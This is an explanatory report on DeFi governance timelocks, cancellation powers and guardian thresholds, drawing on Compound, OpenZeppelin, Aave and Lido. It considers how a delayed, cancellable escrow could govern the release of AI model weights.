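# Governance timelocks with cancellation windows, and their use for releasing AI model weights

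## What is a governance timelock, and why would anyone attach one to AI weights?

A governance timelock is a program that makes an approved decision wait for a set time before it can take effect. It comes from decentralized finance, or DeFi, which consists of lending, trading and insurance services that run as software on blockchains and often change their rules by vote. While a decision waits, anyone can read what it will do. People who object can take their money out, and in many designs some person or group can cancel the decision. If nobody cancels it, the decision can take effect without further approval.

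A rule of that kind might also be useful in AI policy. States that agree not to build the most advanced AI models could ask for guaranteed access to such a model in return. The firmest guarantee is a copy that reaches them automatically, but nobody can recall that copy if the model turns out to be dangerous. A waiting period with a power to cancel is firmer than a promise that the other side can break, and it still allows the release to be stopped before it happens.

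### Programs that hold money

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. The computers add entries in batches, called blocks, under shared rules, and no operator can alter the record alone. Users appear on it only as addresses, and whoever has an address's secret key can spend what the address holds. Some blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which run as written when someone calls them. Of these blockchains, Ethereum holds the most DeFi money. A smart contract can receive, hold and pay out money without a bank.

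A DeFi protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer a service. In a lending protocol such as Compound, depositors place tokens in a contract, borrowers borrow them against collateral, and the contract keeps the accounts. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) report in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that users had placed more than $150 billion in DeFi protocols as of May 2024.

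Software needs repairs, and a lending protocol has to adjust its interest rates and collateral rules. Developers therefore often make a protocol upgradeable, which means that some address can change the settings or replace the code while the deposits stay in place. Whoever controls that address effectively controls the money, because even if a contract lets only the depositor withdraw, they can remove that rule by replacing the code.

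The payments project UPCX lost money this way. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that an attacker with administrative access altered a function named withdrawByAdmin and moved 18.4 million tokens, 2.36 percent of the total supply, in a single transaction. UPCX imposed waiting times on users' withdrawals and on governance proposals, but not on its administrators.

### Votes in place of an owner

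To keep such power out of one person's hands, many protocols give it to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members make decisions through votes that smart contracts count and often carry out. Voting power normally comes from holding a governance token, which can be traded. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, compare these tokens to company shares with voting rights. They also explain that DAOs do not give each person one vote because one person can open any number of addresses, and the blockchain offers no way to tell. Holders who do not want to follow every vote can often delegate their voting power while keeping their tokens.

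Anyone with money can buy votes, and the potential gain can be large. Feichtinger and colleagues estimate that DAOs control more than $30 billion in their treasuries. Formal voting can also hide one person's control over a project. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) reports that the developer of a project called mini dao kept control of the functions that set how long a vote lasts and how much voting power a proposer needs.

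Pahari and colleagues examined 48 large DAOs. Half of them vote on a separate website and rely on trusted people to carry out the result. Those people nearly always use a multisig, an account that requires signatures from at least k of its n keyholders, and they can refuse to sign a proposal they think is malicious. The other 24 DAOs vote on the blockchain itself, where any address can trigger a proposal that has passed, so a proposal can take effect without any further human judgment.

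In April 2022, an attacker exploited the voting system of Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a token meant to hold a stable price. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no collateral and is repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy a two-thirds majority of the votes, then used an emergency function to execute a malicious proposal at once. The attack caused roughly $182 million in damage, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. A delay after the vote would have given developers and depositors some time to see the proposal and respond, though it would not have undone the borrowed majority.

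### One proposal from submission to execution

An ordinary case from Compound shows the usual sequence. Other DAOs, including Uniswap, run on voting contracts derived from Compound's design. In July 2025, Compound's token holders voted on whether to end early a contract with OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits smart contracts. *OpenZeppelin Security Partnership* (2025), on Tally, a website where DAO members follow and cast votes, preserves the proposal's text and the times.

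The proposal went onto the blockchain on 2 July at 10:36. Compound's published rules, which describe an earlier version of its voting contract, require a proposer to have at least 25,000 votes in the COMP token, their own or delegated. Forum discussions and informal polls often come first, but many DAOs don't require them. A proposal contains the exact function calls that the contracts will run if the vote succeeds, along with a description in ordinary language. This one contained a single call, terminateStream, which would stop the payments to OpenZeppelin after 60 days' notice.

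A two-day review period followed. When that period ends, Compound's contract records how many votes each address has. Tokens bought later do not count, so an attacker has to buy them early, while others can still notice. Voting then lasts three days. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favor. This one received about 651,000 votes in favor and 11 against.

On 7 July at 07:00 someone queued the proposal in the timelock, which started a two-day delay. Under Compound's rules any address may queue it, including an outsider's, and any address may execute it after the delay. Someone executed it on 9 July at 07:10, ten minutes after the delay ended. The whole process, from submission to execution, took about three and a half hours less than seven days. Compound gives a week as the minimum, but it measures the review and the vote in blocks, not hours, which probably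 explains the difference.

The wait protects users only if nobody can bypass it. At Compound, the timelock controls every contract in the protocol, so any change to them has to pass through the queue. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide for developers, likewise recommends that the timelock hold the funds and the ownership rights. An administrative key that bypasses the timelock, like the one at UPCX, would let the founders do in a minute what the voters have to wait two days for.

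The same wait applies to far larger decisions. In December 2025 the holders of UNI, the governance token of the exchange protocol Uniswap, voted on a package that Adams, Ng and Walsh had set out in *UNIfication* as eight function calls. One of them sent 100 million UNI, worth about $600 million according to BeInCrypto's *Uniswap Triggers Deflationary Loop with $600 Million Treasury Contraction* (2025), from the treasury to an address from which nobody can spend. The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) reported a vote of more than 125 million to 742, but the package still had to sit in a two-day timelock. There seems little reason for a near-unanimous vote to shorten the wait, since an attacker who has bought enough tokens can also produce one, and nobody can reverse the destruction of tokens.

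### What the delay is for

Compound describes its timelock as a "time-delayed, opt-out" way of upgrading. Everyone is presumed to consent to an upgrade, and the delay gives those who don't time to refuse in one of two ways.

One is exit, which means withdrawing one's funds from a protocol before a disputed change takes effect. OpenZeppelin gives this as the reason for adding a timelock. Users can exit without a majority or anyone's permission, but they must notice the change in time and have funds that are free to move. Compound protects exit even in an emergency. The group that can pause the protocol can halt new loans and some other operations, but it cannot stop depositors from redeeming their tokens or borrowers from repaying.

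The other is cancellation. The cancellation window is the time between queueing and execution when someone can still cancel the action. Pahari and colleagues found that 38 of the 48 DAOs they studied allow somebody to cancel a proposal after its submission, and that the lending protocol Aave had cancelled nine proposals that had already passed their votes. Besides stopping an attack, a DAO may cancel a proposal because it contains a bug that nobody saw during the vote or because the market has moved since. Many DAOs give the power to a guardian, a person or group, usually a multisig, that may cancel or pause but may not start actions of its own. Compound's voters gave that role to a community multisig and extended it by twelve months in September 2025, as Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) shows. Some protocols go further and appoint a security council,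 a multisig with emergency powers that often include skipping the delay.

A depositor who leaves in time is safe whatever happens to the proposal, but leaving does not protect the DAO's treasury or depositors who were not watching. Cancelling the proposal protects all of them. However, it lets a handful of people overrule a vote, which Pahari and colleagues count as a real loss of decentralization.

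Of the 24 DAOs in the study that vote on the blockchain, nine had no delay, so a proposal could take effect as soon as it passed. The other fifteen waited between one and three days. The study covered the DAOs with the largest treasuries in May 2024, and some have since changed their rules, but even in that wealthy group a user who wanted to leave might have had only one day to do it.

### The AI question

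The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it for other purposes. Companies that keep their weights private sell access instead. Customers send questions over the internet, and the company's computers return answers. These customers depend on the company, and on the government that regulates it, every time they use the model.

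Suppose a group of states agreed not to build frontier models, meaning those at or near the limit of current capability, because they judged a race to build them too dangerous. They would want something in return, most obviously access to a frontier model that somebody else builds, and they would have good reason to fear losing that access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes this fear among mid-sized economies that have made no such agreement. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A state outside the leading pair can adopt foreign models and accept that the supplier may degrade the service or cut it off, or it can hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. The paper argues that freely published models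 offer only partial relief, because security agencies are likely to press for an end to publication as models grow more capable.

The memo proposes that these countries build frontier models jointly, which is the opposite of promising not to build them. It is therefore evidence that the fear exists, but not an argument for the bargain. If anything, the fear should be stronger under the bargain, since a state that had given up its own research program would have nothing to fall back on when the service stopped.

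Automatic release would address this problem. The builder would place the model in escrow, meaning that third parties hold the encrypted weights or the key to them until a condition is met. The key cannot simply be stored in a smart contract, because everyone can read what a blockchain stores. With threshold decryption, the key exists only as shares, and any k of the n holders can decrypt together while fewer cannot. If nine institutions hold shares and any five suffice, four corrupt holders cannot leak the model, and four who refuse or lose their shares cannot block its release. Once the condition is met, the weights are released even if the builder has changed its mind.

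Publication is final, because thousands of people may copy the file within hours and no later vote can delete the copies. If testers then find that the model gives effective help with, say, building a biological weapon, the states that insisted on an irrevocable promise to release the weights will be unable to withdraw them. A cancellation window is a compromise in which the release would enter a queue, wait for a short time, and go ahead unless those with the power to cancel could show that the model had proved dangerous. This hypothetical scheme combines the DeFi delay with ordinary cryptography and is not taken from a published proposal.

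A timelock on AI weights also doesn't give the people at risk a chance to exit. Depositors who distrust a queued change can withdraw their money before it takes effect, but people whom a released model might harm have no similar way out. Their protection depends entirely on cancellation, and so on who can cancel the release and what they can learn before the delay ends.

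## How does a timelock contract queue, delay and cancel an action?

Developers often start from one of two published timelock contracts. Compound's Timelock dates from 2019, and OpenZeppelin added TimelockController to its free contract library in November 2020. The two contracts differ in how long an approval stays valid and in how they divide the powers to queue, cancel and execute actions.

### Compound's Timelock

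Until 2019, Compound's administrators could change the protocol without notice. In its audit of the new Timelock, OpenZeppelin (2019) welcomed the end of these "instant, forced" upgrades.

Only one address, the admin, can call the Timelock functions that queue, cancel and execute. At Compound that address belongs to the voting contract. Outsiders queue or execute a passed proposal by calling the voting contract, which checks the result of the vote and then calls the Timelock. When Compound prepared to replace its voting contract in 2021, the plan that OpenZeppelin (2021) audited included a proposal to make the new contract the admin. The blogger cursedid0l points out in *compound v2 proposal execution and timelock* that this arrangement let the Timelock keep its control over the rest of the protocol, while Compound had to update only one field.

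The explorer website of PulseChain, a blockchain that began as a copy of Ethereum, shows the Timelock's source code. To queue an action, the admin supplies five values: the address of the contract to call, the amount of ether (Ethereum's currency) to send, the name of the function to run, the input for that function, and the earliest time of execution (the "eta"). The call fails if the eta is earlier than the current time plus the delay. Otherwise the contract uses a hash function to turn the five values into a short fingerprint that in practice no other input shares. It then marks the fingerprint as queued and writes all five values to a public log.

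Anyone who later executes or cancels the action must supply the same five values again. If any value differs, the fingerprint differs too, and the contract has no entry for it. So nobody can queue a harmless action and execute a different one in its place.

Cancelling removes the mark from the fingerprint. The cancel function doesn't check the time, so the admin can cancel an action after its eta as long as nobody has executed it. That extra time is of little practical use, because someone may execute the action within minutes, as happened after the vote on OpenZeppelin's contract.

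The execute function checks that the action is in the queue, that its eta has arrived, and that no more than 14 days have passed since then. An action that nobody executes within those 14 days, called the grace period, lapses. If all the checks succeed, the contract removes the action from the queue and makes the call. If the call fails, for instance because the treasury holds too few tokens for a payment, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, so the action stays in the queue and anyone can try again until the grace period ends.

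The code allows a delay of between two and 30 days, and Compound deployed the contract with a two-day delay (172,800 seconds). Compound added the 30-day limit after OpenZeppelin noticed, in the 2019 audit, that a single malformed input could accidentally set an enormous delay. Any correction would have to wait out that delay, which would make the Timelock and the administrative powers it held useless.

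That limit applies to the general setting, not to individual actions. Immunefi's *timelock eta variable can be set further*, a bug report on the exchange protocol DeGate, describes a timelock with the same queue function and a maximum delay of 365 days. Its admin can still give one action an eta many years away. The admin can cancel the action and queue it again, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

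### One change, cancelled and then left alone

Suppose Compound's voters approve a new collateral rule, and someone queues it at noon on 1 March. With a two-day delay, the eta is noon on 3 March. On 2 March a developer finds a misplaced decimal point, and at noon that day someone with the power to cancel the rule does so. Anyone who tries to execute it on 3 March gets an error because it is no longer in the Timelock's queue. The voters can still adopt a corrected rule, but it needs a new proposal and another two days in the queue.

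If nobody finds the error and cancels the rule, anyone can execute it from noon on 3 March until noon on 17 March. After that, every attempt fails because the approval has expired. The contract still marks the rule as queued because the code doesn't remove expired entries, but the mark has no effect.

Letting old approvals lapse protects users. A collateral rule that made sense in March might be dangerous by the following winter, after prices have moved and the people who voted for it have stopped paying attention.

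In the first version of the example, the person who cancelled the faulty rule didn't need a vote, which would have taken too long. A proposal under Compound's rules takes about a week, so even a proposal to cancel the rule submitted as soon as it entered the queue could not have taken effect until about 8 March, five days after the rule would have. Compound therefore lets certain people, including its guardian, cancel without a vote.

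Element, a protocol for fixed-rate lending, requires a vote to remove an action from its timelock. According to its documentation, the effective waiting period is therefore the delay minus the minimum voting time. Element lets a few designated addresses extend the wait for an action once, by slightly more than a vote takes, to give voters time to cancel it. These addresses can't cancel actions themselves.

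### OpenZeppelin's TimelockController

TimelockController splits the powers that Compound gives a single admin among four roles. Proposers queue actions (OpenZeppelin calls this scheduling), cancellers cancel them, executors execute them, and admins decide who has which role. One address can have several roles, and several addresses can share a role. OpenZeppelin's reference documentation, *Governance*, describes a common setup in which a DAO or a multisig is the only proposer. The contract's source code, OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController*, also makes each initial proposer a canceller when the contract is deployed.

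A proposer schedules an operation, which is one function call or a batch of them. A batch either succeeds completely or has no effect. Each operation's identifier is a hash of the address to call, the amount to send, the input data, a predecessor and a salt. The predecessor, if there is one, is an operation that must happen first. The salt is an arbitrary value that distinguishes otherwise identical operations, such as the same payment in two different months. If a proposer tries to schedule the second payment with the same salt, the call fails because the identifier already exists.

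OpenZeppelin's identifier, unlike Compound's fingerprint, doesn't include the time of execution. If a proposer reschedules a cancelled operation, it can therefore have the same identifier as before, and anyone who objected to it the first time can recognize it.

The contract stores one number for each identifier, and the state of the operation follows from that number:

- **Unset.** The number is zero, because nobody has scheduled the operation.
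- **Waiting.** A proposer has scheduled the operation with at least the minimum delay, and the number is the time when the delay ends.
- **Ready.** That time has arrived. The number hasn't changed, and nobody has to do anything to bring this state about.
- **Done.** Someone has executed the operation, and the contract has set the number to one. Nobody can run, cancel or reschedule it under that identifier.

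An operation can be cancelled while it is Waiting or Ready. Cancelling deletes its stored timestamp and returns it to Unset, so if a proposer schedules it again, the delay starts over.

TimelockController has no grace period. If the faulty collateral rule had been in this contract, it would still have been Ready after 17 March, and any executor could have run it a year later. If a DAO changes its mind about an approved operation, someone therefore has to cancel it.

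### Why anyone may execute

OpenZeppelin lets a project give the executor role to everyone, even if the contract controls other people's money. The executor doesn't decide anything, because the proposers have already fixed the action's contents, the delay is over, and the hash prevents any alteration.

Open execution prevents a silent veto. If only a few people could execute, they could do nothing and block a change that voters had approved, without having to explain why. They could also lose their keys. OpenZeppelin warns that a contract without at least one proposer and one executor is locked, and any money inside would be stuck. Open execution is also more convenient, since a multisig that has proposed an operation doesn't have to collect signatures again to carry it out.

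Open execution leaves cancellers no extra time. A stranger could run the operation in the first block after the delay ends, so a warning that arrives an hour late is probably useless. If only the DAO's own multisig can execute, its members can hold off while they look into a late warning.

### Why a change to the delay must wait too

If an administrator could set the delay directly, they could set it to zero, queue and execute a new version of the protocol's code, and withdraw the deposits, all within a minute. Users would learn of the change only after losing their deposits.

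Both contracts prevent this by accepting a new delay only when the call comes from the timelock itself. The timelock makes that call only after someone has queued the change as an ordinary action and the old delay has passed, so users have the full period to notice that somebody wants to shorten their warning time. Maple, a lending protocol, lets its administrators set a different delay for each function. Its *Governor Timelock* applies the same rule to each one, so a new delay for a function can take effect only after that function's old delay has passed.

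Compound's voters can't set the delay below two days, even unanimously, because the minimum is a constant in the code. TimelockController has no hard-coded minimum. Its proposers can reduce the delay to zero after waiting out the existing delay once, and then never have to wait again. A scheduled operation that cuts the delay to zero is therefore about as alarming as one that empties the treasury.

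In both contracts, a new delay applies only to actions queued after the change. A DAO therefore cannot postpone a hostile action already in its queue by lengthening the delay.

The admin role in TimelockController creates a separate problem. A project can appoint an outside admin to help with the initial setup, who can add and remove proposers, executors and cancellers without waiting. An outside admin can't change the delay, but they could make themselves a proposer, schedule a theft and take the canceller role away from everyone else. Users would see the operation during the two-day delay, but nobody else could stop it. OpenZeppelin recommends that the outside admin give up the role after setup, so that the timelock administers itself and role changes are also delayed.

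When a timelock administers itself, a proposer who can also cancel operations can cancel the one that would remove them. OpenZeppelin calls this a "proposer fight" and warns against having several proposers for that reason.

A 2021 bug showed what someone who can set the delay to zero could do. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* explains that the function that executes a batch made all the calls before checking whether the operation was Ready. The developers had reasoned that the blockchain would reverse all the calls if the check failed, but they overlooked that the calls themselves could change the result of the check.

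An attacker with the executor role could submit a batch that nobody had scheduled. The first call set the minimum delay to zero, which the contract allowed because the call came from the timelock itself. Another call gave the proposer role to an address the attacker controlled. That address then scheduled the running batch with no delay. The contract checked whether the operation was Ready only after making these calls, so the check passed, and the attacker controlled the timelock and everything it owned.

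Where the executor role was open, anyone could have done this. OpenZeppelin found 316 copies of the contract on five blockchains and classed nine as critical because their executor role was open. As far as it could tell, none of the nine had assets at risk. The only known use of the bug was by one of the affected projects, to close its own executor role without waiting out the delay. OpenZeppelin fixed the bug by adding a second check before the batch starts. Its automated tests had run every line of the contract, but evidently not in the sequence that triggered the bug.

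### Cancelled in one contract, executable in another

A DAO with a timelock records each queued proposal in both the voting contract and the timelock. A cancellation that changes only the voting contract's record doesn't work.

In February 2025, reviewers found this flaw in the code of Regnum Aurum Acquisition Corp (RAAC), a project dealing in tokens for real-world assets. They were taking part in a contest run by CodeHawks, a platform where reviewers compete to find flaws for prize money. RAAC had written its own timelock, which was also named TimelockController but, unlike OpenZeppelin's, had a grace period.

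CodeHawks' *Unsynchronized cancel functions in the Governance and TimelockController contracts* describes how a cancelled proposal can still take effect. After a proposal passes its vote and enters the timelock, its proposer cancels it in the voting contract, which records it as cancelled and would no longer execute it. But the voting contract sends nothing to the timelock, so the delay continues to run. When it ends, anyone with the executor role can execute the proposal by calling the timelock directly.

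CodeHawks' *Timelock Controller Retains Canceled Proposals* (2025) reproduces another reviewer's test, which took a proposal through the vote and into the timelock, cancelled it and moved the clock past the delay. The timelock still reported the operation as ready. When an executor then tried to execute the operation, the timelock made the proposal's function call, which failed only because the test proposal contained dummy data.

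The contest's judge accepted the finding and rated it medium. The rating may not have been higher partly because an administrator with the canceller role could still cancel the operation in the timelock itself, the remedy given in CodeHawks' *Inconsistent State Between Governance and TimelockController After Proposal Cancellation* (2025). But the administrator would first have to realize that the earlier cancellation had failed. Anyone who looked up the proposal in the voting contract would have seen it listed as cancelled, and a depositor about to withdraw might have decided to stay. The flaw is, if anything, worse when outsiders can call the timelock, because CodeHawks' *Core Contracts* (2025) notes that cancelling there is then the only way to prevent execution.

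The reviewers suggested two repairs. The voting contract's cancel function could also cancel the operation in the timelock, which requires the voting contract to have the canceller role there. Or the voting contract could forbid cancellation once a proposal is in the queue. The second repair would make the two records agree, but it would remove the voting contract's power to cancel during the delay, when users most need it. CodeHawks' *Queued proposals still be canceled and executed* gives a reason to remove that power, objecting that a single proposer could cancel something the voters had already approved.

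With OpenZeppelin's module for connecting a voting contract to TimelockController, a cancellation in the voting contract also cancels the operation in the timelock. But a DAO that installs the module can still be unable to cancel, because by default only the original proposer can use the public cancel function, and only before voting starts. To allow later cancellations, developers have to build the access themselves or give the timelock's canceller role to someone who can use it.

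In *Governor 5.0 GovernorTimelockControl*, a post on OpenZeppelin's forum, the developer 0xMySt1c describes a related problem. They tested a case in which a DAO finds a bug in a queued proposal and passes a second proposal to cancel it. This would take time, and the second proposal also failed, because an executed proposal's call comes from the timelock, which didn't have the canceller role in its own contract. A DAO could check for this gap safely by queueing a harmless proposal and trying to cancel it.

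A cancellation therefore has to take effect where the action is executed. In the hypothetical escrow for AI weights, the institutions holding the key shares carry out the release, so an official cancellation announcement can't stop it by itself. In the five-of-nine example, at least five institutions have to receive the announcement, believe it and withhold their shares.

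## Who is given the power to cancel, and how many of them must agree?

DAOs give the power to cancel to the person who made the proposal, to a small committee, or to the users whose money is at stake. Cancelling has to be easy enough that a harmful action doesn't take effect while people are still collecting signatures, but hard enough that one careless or hostile person can't block whatever the voters decide.

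### What large DAOs have chosen

Pahari and colleagues excluded from their sample DAOs in which only a closed group can vote and those that had held no vote in the six months before May 2024. For the remaining 48, they read the documentation and the published code of the voting contracts, and collected data from those contracts using their own copy of Ethereum's full history.

The finding that 38 of the 48 DAOs allow somebody to cancel a proposal overstates how common deliberate vetoes are. The 38 include all 24 DAOs that vote on a website, because their multisigs can refuse to sign. In 22 of those 24, approval and execution happen in a single transaction, so users have no public queue to watch.

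The 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain need an explicit power to cancel, because anyone can execute a proposal that has passed. Eleven of them give it to a veto authority, usually a multisig, and nine give it to the proposer. Six do both, so 14 allow some form of cancellation and ten allow none. Even a veto authority has little time to act after a vote, since none of these DAOs delays execution by more than three days.

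Pahari and colleagues also count 15 DAOs in which nobody could stop a malicious proposal. That is two more than the 13 left after subtracting the 11 DAOs with a veto authority from the total of 24. The extra two are probably Lido and Frax, which each ran a second voting system without a veto. The counts also reflect a slightly later date than the sample, since they include a veto authority that Compound gained only in August 2024.

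### The proposer

Letting proposers cancel their own proposals is easy to defend, because a large token holder with little technical skill may submit a change that contains a bug. If the proposer withdraws it, someone else can fix the code and propose it again.

Uniswap and Ampleforth allow only the proposer to cancel. This gives no protection against a hostile proposer, who has no reason to withdraw. Pahari and colleagues list both among seven DAOs that remain open to the kind of attack that hit Compound in July 2024, when someone who had bought tokens pushed through a payment from the treasury.

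In many DAOs, anyone can also cancel a proposal if the proposer's votes fall below a minimum before execution. This stops an attacker from buying tokens, winning the vote and selling them immediately, but it doesn't stop one who is willing to hold the tokens for two more days.

Proposers who can cancel after the vote can also misuse that power by discarding the result and forcing everyone to vote again. OpenZeppelin's default rule prevents this by ending the proposer's power to cancel when voting starts. An optional module adds a guardian who can cancel at any stage, but if a DAO installs the module without naming a guardian, proposers get that wider power instead.

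### A guardian

Compound's first guardian could cancel any proposal before execution and replace the Timelock's admin without a vote, according to OpenZeppelin's (2020) audit of the protocol's new voting contract. Whoever held the guardian account could have taken over the protocol. By July 2024 Compound had no guardian, so nobody could cancel the hostile proposal when it passed. The next month, voters approved a guardian that can only cancel, by 1,398,783 votes to none.

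Aave's Governance Emergency Guardian has nine members, and any five can cancel a proposal. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) reported a threshold of six out of ten. A different group, with a threshold of four out of seven, can pause Aave's markets. The lower threshold makes sense because a pause may have to happen within minutes, while the guardian that cancels proposals has the whole waiting period to reach its members.

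When Aave Labs, a company that develops the Aave protocol, proposed new guardian members in 2026, it argued for keeping a human guardian because Aave's software cannot judge whether a proposal is malicious. The company also proposed publishing only the members' signing addresses, not their names, to protect them from phishing and coercion. Each member would have to use a hardware wallet and check every transaction independently before signing.

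A small DAO may need a guardian more than a large one does, because its votes cost less to buy. *Grant CANCELLER_ROLE to Ops Multisig for Emergency Governance Protection* (Saulius, 2026) describes a DAO whose quorum of INT tokens was worth about $7,000, so an attacker could buy enough votes to empty the treasury and spend less than it held. The proposal would let the project's multisig cancel queued actions but not propose or execute them. It names four grounds for cancelling: an evident attempt to drain the treasury or seize privileges, a payload that differs from its description, signs that somebody has captured the vote, and a critical bug. The multisig should publish its reasons after each cancellation.

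Only the members' promise holds them to these grounds, because the timelock checks that the call to cancel comes from the right address but not why it was made.

### The people whose money is at stake

Lido lets users take part directly. It accepts deposits of ether and stakes them, locking them up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. Depositors receive a token called stETH that represents their stake. Holders of another token, LDO, vote on the protocol's rules, so people with no deposit can change the terms for those who have one.

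Lido uses Easy Track for routine business, such as grants within an agreed budget. Lido's *Governance Stack* explains that only authorized multisigs can start a motion, which passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5 percent of all LDO object. That is about five million LDO, out of a supply of about one billion. No one has to vote in favor, which saves voters time and transaction fees.

Such a system depends on restricting who can start motions. If anyone could, an attacker could submit harmful motions until the objectors got tired and missed one. Lido also limits the number of active motions to 20. During the system's design, *LIP-3* proposed that nobody should be able to raise the objection threshold above five percent or shorten the objection period to less than 48 hours. Without such limits, a later vote could make objecting practically impossible while leaving the procedure in place.

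Easy Track lets LDO holders check their own committees but gives depositors no say. Dual Governance, which LDO holders approved in June 2025, lets depositors delay changes. A change to the protocol now waits at least three days, plus another 24 hours once it has been scheduled. During that time, depositors who object can lock their stETH in a separate escrow contract. Locking one percent of all stETH blocks every change in the queue for at least five days. The block lengthens with the amount locked, up to 45 days at ten percent. If it lengthens linearly, locking 5.5 percent would block changes for about 25 days.

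If ten percent is still locked when the 45 days end, the depositors begin to exit, which Lido calls a "rage quit". No change can take effect until all the locked tokens have been converted back into ether. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains that the delay is flexible because withdrawals can take weeks or months when many people leave Ethereum staking at once. With a fixed delay of a few days, most depositors would still be waiting for their money when the change took effect.

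Lido's depositors can delay a change and leave, but only LDO holders can cancel it, by a vote. Suppose the LDO holders decide to remove one of the companies that run Lido's servers without knowing why that company matters. Depositors lock enough stETH to delay the removal, the LDO holders reconsider and cancel it, and the depositors take their tokens back. If a hostile buyer of LDO controls the vote and refuses to cancel, depositors who leave in time lose nothing by having no veto.

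Objecting ties up depositors' money. According to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, nobody can take tokens back once the exit has begun, and the ether stays locked for another 60 to 180 days, though LDO holders cannot reach it. When a user in the discussion of Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* asked whether fraudsters could use the system to obstruct useful decisions, the reply was that they would have to lock up one percent of all deposits just to cause a delay. This requirement deters nuisance objections, but it also means that small depositors can have an effect only if many of them act together.

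CoW Protocol and SuperRare let anyone dispute a reported vote result. Both hold their votes on a website, and anyone who puts up a deposit can then report on the blockchain that a proposal has passed. Anyone else can put up a deposit to dispute the report, and token holders of another protocol, UMA, decide who is right. The loser forfeits their deposit. This stops false reports, but it doesn't stop a harmful proposal that won its vote.

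### Fewer signatures to stop than to act

If five of seven members must sign to approve an action, cancelling it may need a different threshold. Members can take days to collect signatures for an approval, but a cancellation has a deadline, which often falls on a weekend or during an attack.

Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply and records them on Ethereum, separated the threshold for cancelling from the threshold for approving. *Timelock Guard* (Cuesta Cañada, 2026) describes an add-on for multisigs that makes each approved transaction wait. It is mainly meant to stop thieves who have obtained enough signatures by stealing keys or deceiving members. The delay gives members time to see the fraudulent transaction in the queue and cancel it.

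At first, one member's signature is enough to cancel a transaction. If the threshold stayed there, a thief with one stolen key could cancel every transaction and paralyze the multisig. So the threshold rises by one after each consecutive cancellation and returns to one after a transaction goes through.

The cancellation threshold is capped at the number of signatures needed to approve a transaction or the number of members needed to block one by refusing to sign, whichever is smaller. In a five-of-seven multisig, three refusals leave only four possible signatures, so the cap is three. Raising it further would achieve nothing, since thieves with three keys could already block every transaction by refusing to sign.

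In that multisig, a thief with one key can cancel a transaction, but cancelling its replacement takes two signatures. Once the replacement goes through, the thief can do the same to the next transaction. One stolen key can therefore make the members approve every transaction twice, and two keys can make them do it three times, but only three keys can stop them altogether. The members have to wait out the delay each time, so the thief can cause long hold-ups.

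The rising threshold also makes it harder for honest members to stop thieves who have enough keys to approve transactions. The thieves can queue one theft after another, and each cancellation makes the next cancellation harder. Cuesta Cañada expects the protocol to pause in that case. The members can then clear the entire queue with one call.

Timelock Guard gives the people who approve the power to cancel as well. This protects them from impostors, but users who distrust those people still have to leave before the delay ends.

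### How the threshold changes the odds

A simple model shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a guardian has seven members who decide independently. Each member has a 0.8 probability of noticing a harmful proposal and signing the cancellation in time, and a 0.05 probability of wrongly signing a cancellation of a harmless one. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

If one signature is enough, a needed cancellation fails only when all seven members fail to sign, which has a probability of 0.2^7, or about 0.0013 percent. For any threshold *k*, the chance that a needed cancellation succeeds is the sum, over *j* from *k* to 7, of C(7, *j*) × 0.8^*j* × 0.2^(7−*j*), where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of seven. The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful cancellation, with 0.05 in place of 0.8 and 0.95 in place of 0.2.

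| Signatures required | A needed cancellation succeeds | A wrongful cancellation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 0.0006% |

If one signature were enough to cancel, the guardian would stop nearly every attack but also cancel almost a third of all harmless proposals. If five were required, it would almost never cancel a harmless proposal, but about one attack in seven would get through. Requiring three keeps both error rates below one percent.

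The best threshold depends on how harmful a successful attack is compared with a wrongful cancellation. If there are 50 harmless proposals for every harmful one, raising the threshold from three signatures to five prevents about 0.19 wrongful cancellations per harmful proposal but lets through 0.14 more attacks. The higher threshold is therefore better only if an attack is less than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful cancellation. At Compound, a wrongfully cancelled proposal takes about a week to pass again, whereas an attack could drain much of the treasury, so three signatures are clearly better there.

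Lowering the threshold from three to one prevents about 0.005 more attacks but causes about 15 more wrongful cancellations, so it is worthwhile only if an attack does roughly 3,200 times as much harm as a wrongful cancellation. A DAO with a huge treasury might accept that tradeoff in theory, but it would hardly function if 15 of every 50 proposals were wrongly cancelled.

Timelock Guard mostly avoids this problem. In the same model, members would wrongly cancel a harmless transaction in 30.2 percent of cases. Cancelling its replacement would take two signatures, so members would wrongly cancel both in only about 1.3 percent of cases, if their errors on the two are unrelated.

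### When the members are not independent

In practice, members often share an employer, a government or a source of information. If all seven always follow one employer's instructions, they act as a single member. Whatever the threshold, a needed cancellation then succeeds in 80 percent of cases and a wrongful one occurs in five percent.

Partial dependence also does harm. Suppose three of the seven work for the same company and always act together, while the other four act independently. With a threshold of three, the company can cancel anything by itself. Wrongful cancellations rise from 0.38 percent to about 5 percent, and needed ones succeed in 96.4 percent of cases instead of 99.5 percent. Raising the threshold to five stops the company from cancelling alone, but needed cancellations succeed in only 77.8 percent of cases.

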